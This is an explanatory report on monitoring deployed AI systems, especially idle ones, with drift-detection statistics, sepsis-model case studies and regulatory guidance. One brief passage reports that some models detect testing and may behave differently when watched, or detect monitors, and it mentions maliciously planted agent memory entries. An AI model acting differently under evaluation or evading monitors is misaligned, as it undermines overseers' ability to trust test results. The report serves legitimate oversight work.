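# Monitoring deployed AI systems after release, including when they are idle

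## What monitoring a deployed AI system means, and what counts as idle

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of an AI system after it enters real use. Hospitals, government agencies and software companies monitor their systems to learn whether they still perform well, whether their inputs or surroundings have changed, whether anyone is attacking or misusing them, and whether they still comply with the rules. Most monitoring observes a system while people use it, so it has little to observe when a system becomes unfit for its job while nobody is using it.

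A hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and turn the model off in April and back on in July. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that convert a patient's record into a risk score, would not have changed, so the same record would still produce the same score. But the wards might now hold different patients, and doctors might record diagnoses under new codes. An update to the records software might have changed what a field means, and the account the model uses to read laboratory results might have lost its access.

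The example is made up, but real hospitals have run into most of these changes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a widely used sepsis model made by the records company Epic. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts after COVID-19 changed who was in hospital and what a fever was likely to mean. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining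 patients were sicker.

A change in how health data are recorded can quickly make a model's predictions worse. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) trained a model on American patients up to the end of 2013 and tracked its predictions of heart failure and stroke month by month. The predictions worsened slowly at first, then sharply from October to December 2015, as diagnosis codes moved from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth. This happened even though the researchers had translated the old codes into the new ones with the official conversion tables. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the data-management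 program changed, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

### Model and system, provider and deployer

A model is the trained function that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with everything that makes it usable, including data feeds, alert rules, screens and access rights. The system can therefore get worse even if the model doesn't change.

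The AUROC (or AUC), a common measure for risk models, shows how much worse performance gets. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the Epic model's second version in one regional health system, simulated the common hospital practice of muting a patient's alerts for a while after one has fired. With muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, even though the underlying scores were unchanged. This is probably because early false alarms, common in patients who later developed sepsis, silenced the alerts closer to its onset.

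Data feeds can also cause a performance gap, though usually a smaller one. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared how a Michigan model for a hospital-acquired gut infection performed on stored records from 2019–20 and on live data from 2020–21. The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the gap came from how the hospital extracted the data, and little came from new patients or new ways of working. Researchers received the stored records after a day to a week of processing, while the live data arrived within eight hours and was less curated.

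The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, here Epic. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. The provider has the weights and the training data, while the deployer sees the patients and finds out what happened to them. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds the companies that host models, the individual users, and the people affected by a decision, who may not know that an AI system was involved. None of these parties has all the evidence, so a provider can be unaware of a failure that every nurse on a ward has noticed.

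### Why tests before release are not enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines a deployed system as one that is at least partly in operation. It defines monitoring as any kind of measurement after that point. Testing before release mostly takes place in settings that the tester controls.

Real use is less orderly than testing. According to Finlayson and colleagues' supplement, an AI system for diagnosing cataracts scored above 98% in a pilot study and below 89% in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. Test data can also contain clues that real users will not yet have. The Epic sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives 63% for data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% for data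 from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a warning is of little use once they do. General-purpose models are even harder to test because people connect them to browsers, calculators and other AI systems in combinations that, as Stein and Dunlop argue, no tester can anticipate.

Many current systems also give varying outputs. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, unlike a simple risk formula, which always returns the same score for the same record. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. A service that handles the question ten thousand times a day will produce the dangerous answer about ten times.

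Some models detect when someone is testing them. Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in tests and in use. If they do, a good test result is weak evidence about either the model or its risks. Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem because real requests are not staged, but a model might detect a monitor as well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening.

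### What monitors watch, and when

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, and the Australian Government's *Statement 38* sets a similar list for its agencies. The table applies the main items to the sepsis model and adds what a hospital could still learn while nobody is using the model. A probe (third row) is a scheduled test request whose expected result the sender knows.

| What to watch | Question for the hospital | Evidence available while the model is idle |
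|---|---|---|
| Performance | Do high scores go to patients who develop sepsis? | None from live use; the hospital can score recent records once outcomes are known |
| Drift | Have the patients, the records or their link to sepsis changed? | Current patient records, compared with older ones |
| Service health | Does the system answer in time and without errors? | Replies to probes, if the system is running |
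| Security | Has anyone altered the model or misused its access? | File checks and access records |
| Human use | Do nurses act on alerts, ignore them or trust them too much? | Almost none until use resumes |
| Compliance | Does the system meet current law and hospital policy? | The rules and the system's own documents |

Rao and colleagues treat drift as part of performance and add a category for large-scale effects on society, which one hospital could hardly measure alone. Human use deserves its own row. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. At that rate, even a good alert would often go unread.

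Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's own behaviour. Comparing old and new inputs takes little work and needs no users, but it can miss a change in the relation. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied an unmodified model to 152 later patients. Neither the six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst had changed significantly. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its probabilities were too high on average and too extreme. The cause may be overfitting rather than drift, since overly extreme probabilities are also the usual sign of a model fitted too closely to its original data. A hospital that monitored only the inputs would have missed the problem whichever the cause.

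There are two kinds of check, which differ in when they happen. A real-time check examines an input, an output or an action as it happens and can intervene. The course chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* gives the example of a filter that scans a chatbot's reply for personal data and blocks it before the user sees it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes an equivalent monitor for AI systems that act on their own. The monitor detects a mistake or an unauthorised action and triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review.

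Later review uses logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system received, did and returned, and of who changed it. It comes too late to stop the first harm, but it can use ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome, which a real-time check seldom has. For example, when a system scores a patient's risk of infection on Monday, a filter can't tell whether the patient will develop one by Thursday, but a reviewer can compare the score with the outcome on Friday if someone kept the score.

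### Four kinds of idleness

An idle system is a deployed system that is not currently serving any user requests. Monitoring one is difficult largely because error rates are unreliable when there are few requests and undefined when there are none. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of engineering advice on reliability targets, gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour and must answer 99.9% of them correctly. It gets 7,200 requests in 30 days and may fail seven. A single failure makes the error rate for that hour 10% and uses up 13.9% of the month's allowance, so the alarm goes off even when the problem is trivial. With no requests, the error rate is zero divided by zero, so it crosses no threshold and the alarm stays silent even if the system is broken.

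A system that is running but receives no requests, as happens to many at night and at weekends, is in this position. Its data feeds can fail, its security certificates can expire, and if it depends on a model that a supplier hosts online, the supplier can replace that model. Probes, which are artificial requests, restore some signal. Google recommends them but gives two drawbacks. They cover only a small share of the requests that real users make, and their successes can hide real users' failures in the combined figures. Counting probes separately fixes only the second drawback. Systems that compute their predictions in batches and store them also need a check on the age of the newest prediction, because users may go on reading old scores for days after the computation has stopped.

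A system that has been switched off or put into storage cannot respond to test inputs. Its file of weights can still be damaged or tampered with, and a cryptographic hash will show either. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and even a tiny alteration changes it. A matching hash proves that the model is unchanged, but not that the hospital around it is. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* lists the belief that performance stays the same if nobody does anything as a common error about deployment. Useful signals of change in the hospital are notices of software and coding changes, a list of current access rights, and a comparison of this month's patients with those in the training data.

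The hospital could also score the records of the missed months and compare the results with what happened to the patients. Ötles and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution, because stored records are tidier than the live feed the model will have to use. A better test is a silent run, in which the model scores live patients but no clinician sees the results. Ötles and colleagues ran their model this way for a year, and Finlayson and colleagues advise doing so when a hospital brings a model into a new setting. It is less settled whether anyone should keep checking a model while it is in storage. Rao and colleagues list as an open question whether re-evaluation should stop once an organisation withdraws a model.

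Standby systems fall between these cases. A hospital may keep an older model ready in case the main one fails, and use it twice a year. Engineers update the main model, its inputs and its connections, and may forget the spare. So few real uses are weak evidence of reliability. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of 26%. The hospital can test the connection by practicing the switch to the spare. To test the predictions, it can run both models on the same patients and look for growing disagreement. The hospitals in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* did much the same for research. After they moved to the second version of the Epic model, they kept the first running in the background, scoring patients every 15 minutes.

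An agent with no user present is idle in a looser sense. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps, with limited human direction. Some agents have a heartbeat, a timer that wakes them at intervals to look for work. Such an agent may send messages or change files while a monitor that counts user requests reads zero. Its permissions, tools and memory (the notes it keeps from earlier work) can also change each time before it wakes again. The Australian Government's *Statement AGT.8* tells agencies to monitor all three, and suggests checking the memory for stale, duplicated or maliciously planted entries.

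The signals to watch are the agent's sequence of actions, the error messages from its tools, and its use of tokens (the fragments of text suppliers use to measure a model's work). *Statement AGT.8* also recommends a central view of which agents are running. Even with this monitoring, an agent whose timer has stopped looks the same as one with no work, unless the log records every time the agent wakes, including when it finds nothing to do.

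## To 2022: detecting drift, and the evidence that models in use degrade

Most methods for detecting drift come from factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, which plots a measurement, such as the thickness of a part, over time. A centre line marks the usual average, and two limits lie three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally scatter. If nothing has changed and the readings follow a bell curve, only about one in 370 falls outside the limits, so a reading outside them is a good reason to look for a cause. The same chart works for a deployed model if each reading is, say, the share of a week's predictions that turned out wrong.

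### Page's cumulative sum

A control chart judges each reading alone, so it reacts slowly to a small but lasting change. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the deviations up. In its modern form, the test for an increase is:

C(i) = max(0, C(i−1) + y(i) − k)

Here y(i) is how many standard deviations the newest reading is above the usual average. The test subtracts the allowance k each time so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up. Users generally set k to half the shift they want to detect. The total C starts at zero and can't fall below it. When C exceeds a chosen limit, h, the alarm goes off. A second total, built the same way, detects decreases.

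*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with k at 0.5 and h at 5. The readings average 50, with a standard deviation of 5, until the seventh, when the average rises to about 56.5. None of the later readings comes near the control chart's upper limit of 65. But the cumulative sum rises from 0.14 to 4.98 over the first four readings after the change, and the fifth takes it to 5.91, above h, which sets off the alarm.

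The chapter also compares how many readings each method takes, on average, to raise an alarm. In the first row nothing has changed, so every alarm is false and a higher number is better. In the other rows a lower number is better.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Control chart | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
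| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The last column is useful for systems that have been idle. Factories often stop a machine to fix it and can't be sure that the repair worked. In 1982 Lucas and Crosier suggested starting the total at half the alarm limit after a restart. The test then reacts faster but gives slightly more false alarms. A hospital could do the same when it turns a model back on after three months.

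According to *Average Run Length to False Alarm*, mathematicians proved increasingly strong results between 1971 and 1990 about how close the cumulative sum comes to the best possible test. Those proofs assume that the statistician knows exactly how the readings behave before and after the change. Nobody monitoring a sepsis model knows what next year's patients will look like, so the method is still useful there but is no longer guaranteed to be the best.

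### What can change: P(x), P(y) and P(y|x)

Monitoring a predictive model takes more than one chart because the model links an input x, such as a patient's record, to an outcome y, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y) describes how often each outcome occurs. The model estimates P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given a particular input.

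Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define concept drift as a change over time in P(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and outcome. P(x, y) is the probability of the input, P(x), times the probability of the outcome given that input, P(y|x), so a change in either factor can cause drift. They call drift virtual if only P(x) changes, and give the example of a weather model that was trained on autumn data and now receives winter data, although the link between the readings and the weather is the same. Drift is real if P(y|x) changes, for instance when a new strain of an illness alters what a set of symptoms means.

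The outcome frequencies, P(y), can change too. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe label shift, in which P(y) changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Label shift also changes the probability of an outcome given an input. Suppose that a pattern of fever and blood pressure is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a patient with the pattern has a 17% chance of having it. If the share rises to 10% and the pattern remains as common in each group as before, the chance becomes 31%, so a model that still predicts 17% greatly underestimates the risk.

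Real changes rarely fall into only one category. As Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, a flu season changes how many people are ill, while mutations and vaccines change the symptoms of those who are. Changes also differ in speed, and some reverse. Khan and Sadaoui use the term "recurrent drift" for the return of an old pattern, as happens with the seasons. A model that a hospital stores in April may therefore suit the next winter's patients better than July's.

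### Watching the errors: the Drift Detection Method

*Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), by Gama, Medas and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to a model's mistakes. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) traces this family of methods to control charts. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes the Drift Detection Method as the first to set separate levels for a warning and for drift.

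The method assumes that a model makes one prediction at a time and then learns the right answer. After i cases it computes p, the share of predictions that were wrong, and s, the standard deviation to expect in such a share, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/i. While the world is stable, p should hold steady or fall as the model learns. The method remembers p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p-min and s-min, and compares the current sum with them:

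- Warning: p + s is at least p-min + 2 × s-min.
- Drift: p + s is at least p-min + 3 × s-min.

The method saves new cases from the warning onwards. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, the method trains a new model on those cases alone. If the error rate falls back, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has been wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 cases. The warning level is then about 11.9% and the drift level about 12.8%. If the error rate suddenly triples to 30%, the method detects drift after roughly 100 more cases. If the model had handled 10,000 cases before the change, detection would take about 310. The delay is longer because p averages over all cases since the start, so new errors raise it more slowly when there are more earlier cases.

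Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets in which they knew when the rule changed. In one, which sorts objects by size, colour and shape, a decision tree finished with an error rate of 26.5% without the method and 1.6% with it. The perceptron, the simplest of the three kinds of model they tried, gained much less, and on three of the datasets it did slightly worse with detection.

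They also used real records from the electricity market in New South Wales, where nobody knew whether or when drift had occurred. On the last day of data, a model trained on the cases the method selected had an error rate of 10.4%, against 18.7% for a model trained on all the earlier data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. But a day contains only 48 cases, so these rates represent five, nine and six errors. The results for the last week are more informative and show a modest improvement. Out of 336 predictions, the method's model got 67 wrong, and the other two got 79 and 83 wrong.

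The method can't detect a change that leaves the total number of errors the same, a limitation described in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017). If a sepsis model missed 20 more patients a month and raised 20 fewer false alarms, its error rate would stay the same, although the patients would be worse off. A variant from 2006 measures the gaps between errors. Khan and Sadaoui recommend it for gradual change and the original for sudden change, but warn that noisy data can easily trigger the variant.

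### Watching the inputs: the population stability index

Every method so far needs to know which predictions were wrong. A bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays, so banks also compare the people who apply now with those in the data behind the model. Their usual measure is the population stability index. The bank divides applicants into bins, for example by age or income, and computes:

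PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a bin's share of the original applicants, q is its share of the current ones, and ln is the natural logarithm. If two bins each held half the original applicants and now hold 70% and 30% of the current ones, the first contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, and the second contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.102. The index is about 0.17.

Practitioners interpret this number using fixed bands. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the common version, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. On that scale, 0.17 is a small change. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the statistical software company Minitab, sets the threshold for severe change at 0.2, which 0.17 nearly reaches. Yurdakul (2018),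 in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use these bands without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

The objection matters because chance affects small samples much more than large ones. *A critical review* reports a later finding by Yurdakul and Naranjo that a rescaled version of the index follows a standard statistical distribution, the chi-square, which makes it possible to calculate the index's average value when nothing has changed. With ten bins and 100 people in each sample, that average is about 0.18, which the bands count as a small change. With 10,000 people in each sample, the average is about 0.002, so a value of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, yet the bands treat it as insignificant. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) also argues that using the bands leads to a new model too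 often when samples are small and too rarely when they are large.

Chance also makes index values near a cut-off unreliable. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change in one variable that gave an average index above 0.25. The index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the samples, and in those cases a bank relying on that cut-off would have missed the change.

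Rare bins can also distort the index. A group that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 5% adds 0.19 to the index by itself. If a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, the index becomes infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single such bin can dominate the result and set off false alarms. It notes that another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed the logarithm of 2. It also derives margins of error for the stability index and presents them as the first rigorous ones, a claim that seems overstated given Yurdakul's work seven years earlier.

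Even a perfectly measured index doesn't show harm, because it doesn't measure whether the model is right. Suppose the two bins are patients under and over 65, and a model is wrong for 5% of the younger group and 20% of the older one. With equal numbers in each group, the overall error rate is 12.5%. If the share of older patients rises to 70%, the error rate rises to 15.5%, and if their share falls to 30%, the error rate falls to 9.5%. The index is 0.17 in both cases. The index would stay at zero if the mix of ages didn't change, even if P(y|x) changed completely.

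### When there is no traffic

When a system is idle, the index is undefined, as an error rate is, because each bin's share of current inputs is zero divided by zero. Some software adds the same small count to every bin to avoid dividing by zero. With no traffic, this would make the current shares equal. Analysts often choose bins that held equal shares of the original data, in which case the index would be exactly zero and the dashboard would show perfect stability. Error-based methods such as the cumulative sum and the Drift Detection Method keep their last value when there are no new cases, and that value may be months old.

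A monitor for an idle system therefore needs data from somewhere else. One source is new data, such as the records of patients admitted while the model was off. The hospital can compute the index from these records without running the model, but it should compare July's patients with those of earlier summers as well as with the whole training set, or it will mistake a seasonal change for drift. The other source is a set of stored cases, which engineers replay through the system to check whether the outputs match the earlier ones. A mismatch reveals a change in the model or the software around it. Matching outputs, like a matching hash, don't show whether the patients have changed, so a hospital needs both checks.

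### How often models get worse

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) studied how models age when nobody retrains them. They trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and measured the errors as the time since training grew. Performance declined in 91% of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some, the errors varied more over time although the typical error hardly changed, so a monitor that tracks only the average would miss the problem.

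The 91% is the share of models that declined, and is little evidence of whether the decline would have mattered to anyone. The models also ran on stored data, without users who might have noticed a problem or changed their behaviour. Still, the abrupt pattern matches the sudden decline that Lee and colleagues found when diagnosis codes changed. Both results are evidence against checking a model once a year on the assumption that it will decline smoothly between checks.

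The main study of the Epic sepsis model found that it performed poorly, not that it had got worse over time, though people often cite the model as an example of decay. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of health systems had already adopted the model, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

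The study shows that the model transferred poorly, performing well on its developer's data but badly in a new hospital. It can't show that the model got worse at Michigan, because it had no earlier, better result from there to compare with. A drift detector that took the first month of use as its baseline would have missed the problem, because the model was already performing badly that month. Detecting it required testing the model locally against real outcomes.

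*Evaluation and Monitoring* states that COVID-19 changed the relation between inputs and outcomes for virtually every clinical model trained on earlier data. That is plausible for models of fever or breathing trouble, but the evidence does not fully support such a broad claim. The count of sepsis alerts in spring 2020, for example, did not measure accuracy.

Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three drift detectors on medical images with both a natural change, the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and artificial changes. A model's performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed. How well the detectors worked depended heavily on the number of images and the kinds of patients shown.

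Kore and colleagues treat this result as a reason to monitor the images as well as the performance, since a hospital can see a change in the images at once but may have to wait for the correct diagnoses needed to measure performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas would question raising an alarm about a change that leaves performance intact, since investigating it and retraining a model both cost money. The better course probably depends on how long the diagnoses take. A hospital that gets them within days can ignore changes in the images until errors rise, but if they take a year, it is reasonable to accept an occasional false alarm.

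Later work supports the finding about sample size. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, report that methods working without correct answers typically need many cases to detect harm reliably. Khan and Sadaoui's survey (2026) lists the same weakness and adds that such methods are more prone to false alarms.

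The older studies need a qualification for generative AI, because the users change as well as the world. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue that patients and clinicians keep adapting their questions and expectations as they gain experience with a model. The questions in a test set can therefore go out of date even if medicine does not change. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, do not measure how fast this happens. They also doubt that complaints and reports of serious harm will be enough to reveal problems, and recommend regular checks by both the developer and the organisation that uses the product.

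### When the right answer comes late

Every method that counts errors must wait for the true outcomes, which often arrive long after the predictions. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a lender that predicts default within two years must wait two years to know all the outcomes. By then, the model may have approved thousands of bad loans.

The outcomes needed to check a model's predictions can also be missing. A bank, for example, can't see whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In other cases, the model influences the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a false alarm, so the model may look less accurate the more it helps.

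One response is to estimate performance without the correct answers. The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions with an average confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and stays calibrated as conditions change. A change in P(y|x) breaks calibration because the model remains as confident as before about the same inputs, even though their likely outcomes have changed. The method would have misjudged the performance of the postoperative thirst model described earlier, whose probabilities were badly calibrated.

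More elaborate methods also depend on assumptions, though different ones. If only P(x) has changed, analysts can reweight old cases with known answers so that they resemble the new ones. If only P(y) has changed, they can use the model's outputs to estimate how often each answer now occurs. Podkopaev and Ramdas call these assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that two methods from 2024 and 2025, which monitor harm without labels (correct answers), depend on assumptions about the model's calibration or error rates that are hard to check. Estimates made without labels are therefore best used as a stopgap, and a hospital or bank should correct them as soon as real outcomes come in.

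### Looking often without raising false alarms

The other response is to use whatever answers do arrive as soon as they come. But repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a bank runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm every day on new data, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Testing all the data so far, instead of each day's data separately, makes the results overlap, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of yes-or-no results in which the true rate was always 60%, and applied a standard test with a false-alarm level of 10%. The share of simulations with a false alarm stayed within 10% when they tested once, but soon passed 10% when they tested at up to 100 points as the sample grew to 1,000. If an ordinary test is repeated indefinitely as data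 accumulate, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

The standard remedy is to divide the allowed probability of a false alarm among the repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas try a version in which each check gets a smaller share than the one before. If the total is 10%, the first check gets about 6 percentage points and the tenth about 0.06. This limits false alarms, but the later checks require so much evidence that the test becomes slow to detect real harm. The method wastes information because it ignores how much successive checks have in common.

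Their own method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. It can be built from a game in which a gambler bets, at fair odds, against the claim that a model's error rate is no more than 15%. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the stake grows twentyfold, the claim is probably false. Because the limit covers the whole game, the gambler can check the winnings after every bet.

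The monitoring procedure has three steps:

1. Before release, estimate the model's error rate on cases with known answers, and compute an upper bound on it.
2. In use, update a lower bound on the average error rate each time an answer arrives.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before release by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of 1,000 test cases and the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points, about what Podkopaev and Ramdas found in a simulation of that size. If the user tolerates a rise of 5 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on its error rate in use passes 17.5%. If the true error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below the level the user chose. The method still works when the correct answers arrive late or in batches, and it can be used with other measures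 of error that have an upper and lower limit.

The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained to read clean handwritten digits and gave it three kinds of altered image: blurred, shifted to one side, or overlaid with a zigzag. Only the shift consistently harmed the network, although it looks the least damaging to the human eye. In another experiment, which added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to matter. A monitor that looked for any change in the images would have raised an alarm in every case.

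The method's main weakness is that it tracks the average error since the start of monitoring. If a model has handled 1,000 cases with a 10% error rate and the rate then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes another 6,000. The earlier, better results mask the change, which also slows the Drift Detection Method. Starting a new test after every long idle period avoids some of this masking, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

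Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more general fix, which is to start a new test at every moment and raise the alarm when any test does. This guarantees an average time between false alarms, the measure Page used to judge the cumulative sum in 1954, rather than a low probability of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method of this kind, which on average detects more harmful changes sooner.

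Researchers have since tried to use fewer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues combine a few real answers with many artificial ones supplied by a second model. The second model makes mistakes, so the method measures them on the cases where the real answer is known and corrects for them. For example, the second model might label 8% of the unchecked outputs as wrong. If it labels 9% of a checked sample as wrong when the true figure is 14%, that is five percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all outputs is 13%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but it is less precise.

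They tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one human-checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and by step 280 the average error rate had passed the permitted level. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which uses only the checked answers, at about step 530. When a stronger model, GPT-4.1, supplied the artificial answers and their weight was adjusted automatically, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate test on images, the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the older one at about step 800, while a method that used no real answers raised no alarm during the test.

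These gains are useful but small. Even the best version needed about 170 human-checked answers after the harm had become excessive, which is a lot for a hospital department that reviews five cases a week. In most of the experiments the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further. Their guarantee, which they describe as free of assumptions, holds for any kind of shift and any quality of second model, but it requires the checked cases to be a random sample of the same stream as the unchecked ones. Hospitals seldom check at random, because doctors order tests for the patients they are already worried about.

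Zhang and colleagues designed their test for lasting decline. Other recent methods, including one by Timans and colleagues (2025), test for harm at each moment instead of averaging over the past, so they suit sudden or brief failures. Both approaches need new cases and at least a few true answers, so neither works while a system is idle. They can detect a fall in performance but not its cause, which may be new patients, a broken data feed or, where a supplier runs the model, a change to the model.

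## 2011 to 2026: guidance and standards that recommend monitoring

A drift test is useful only if somebody runs it and has the authority to act on the result. Since 2011, bank supervisors, government auditors and standards bodies have published advice on how organisations should arrange this. Most of it is voluntary, whereas the EU AI Act legally requires monitoring for some systems. The advice has expanded to cover attacks, costs and the people who use a system as well as its accuracy, but it is no more precise than before about how often to check or how much decline to accept.

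### Banks: a yearly review, later withdrawn

In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told American banks to keep validating models after putting them into use. By then, banks already relied on models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the letter that accompanied it.

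Monitoring starts when a bank first uses a model for real business. Staff check that the model is installed correctly, in use and performing as intended. They also check that its data are still accurate and complete, that nobody can change its code without approval, and that every change is logged. Where another model or data source exists, they compare the results. The agencies warned banks not to be too reassured by a close match, which is sensible because two models may share the same outdated data.

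The agencies also said that a model probably needs revision if employees often override it, or if their overrides consistently improve the results. Staff at one health system left most of the Epic sepsis model's alerts unacknowledged. A hospital that applied this rule to the Epic model would have had a reason to re-examine the model as well as the nurses' workload.

The agencies told banks to add early-warning measures soon after introducing a model whose forecasts take years to prove right or wrong. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within two years could, for example, count missed payments in the first three months. The bank must still compare the forecasts with the final outcomes, because a borrower who pays on time at first may default later.

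People with no stake in a model should review it, and they need enough influence in the bank to get it changed. The agencies doubted that users would review a model well by themselves, since people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The same doubt applies to any monitoring plan that relies mainly on complaints.

The agencies let banks set the frequency of routine monitoring according to the nature of the model, the supply of new data and the size of the risk, but told them to review each model "at least annually". The yearly review is useful for idle systems because it depends on the date, not the number of users. The agencies also told banks to keep an inventory that included "recently retired" models and stated how long each model should remain valid. If a hospital kept a similar inventory, its stored sepsis model would have an expiry date whether or not anyone was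 using it.

However, if a model is checked once a year and is equally likely to fail on any day, a failure goes undiscovered for six months on average.

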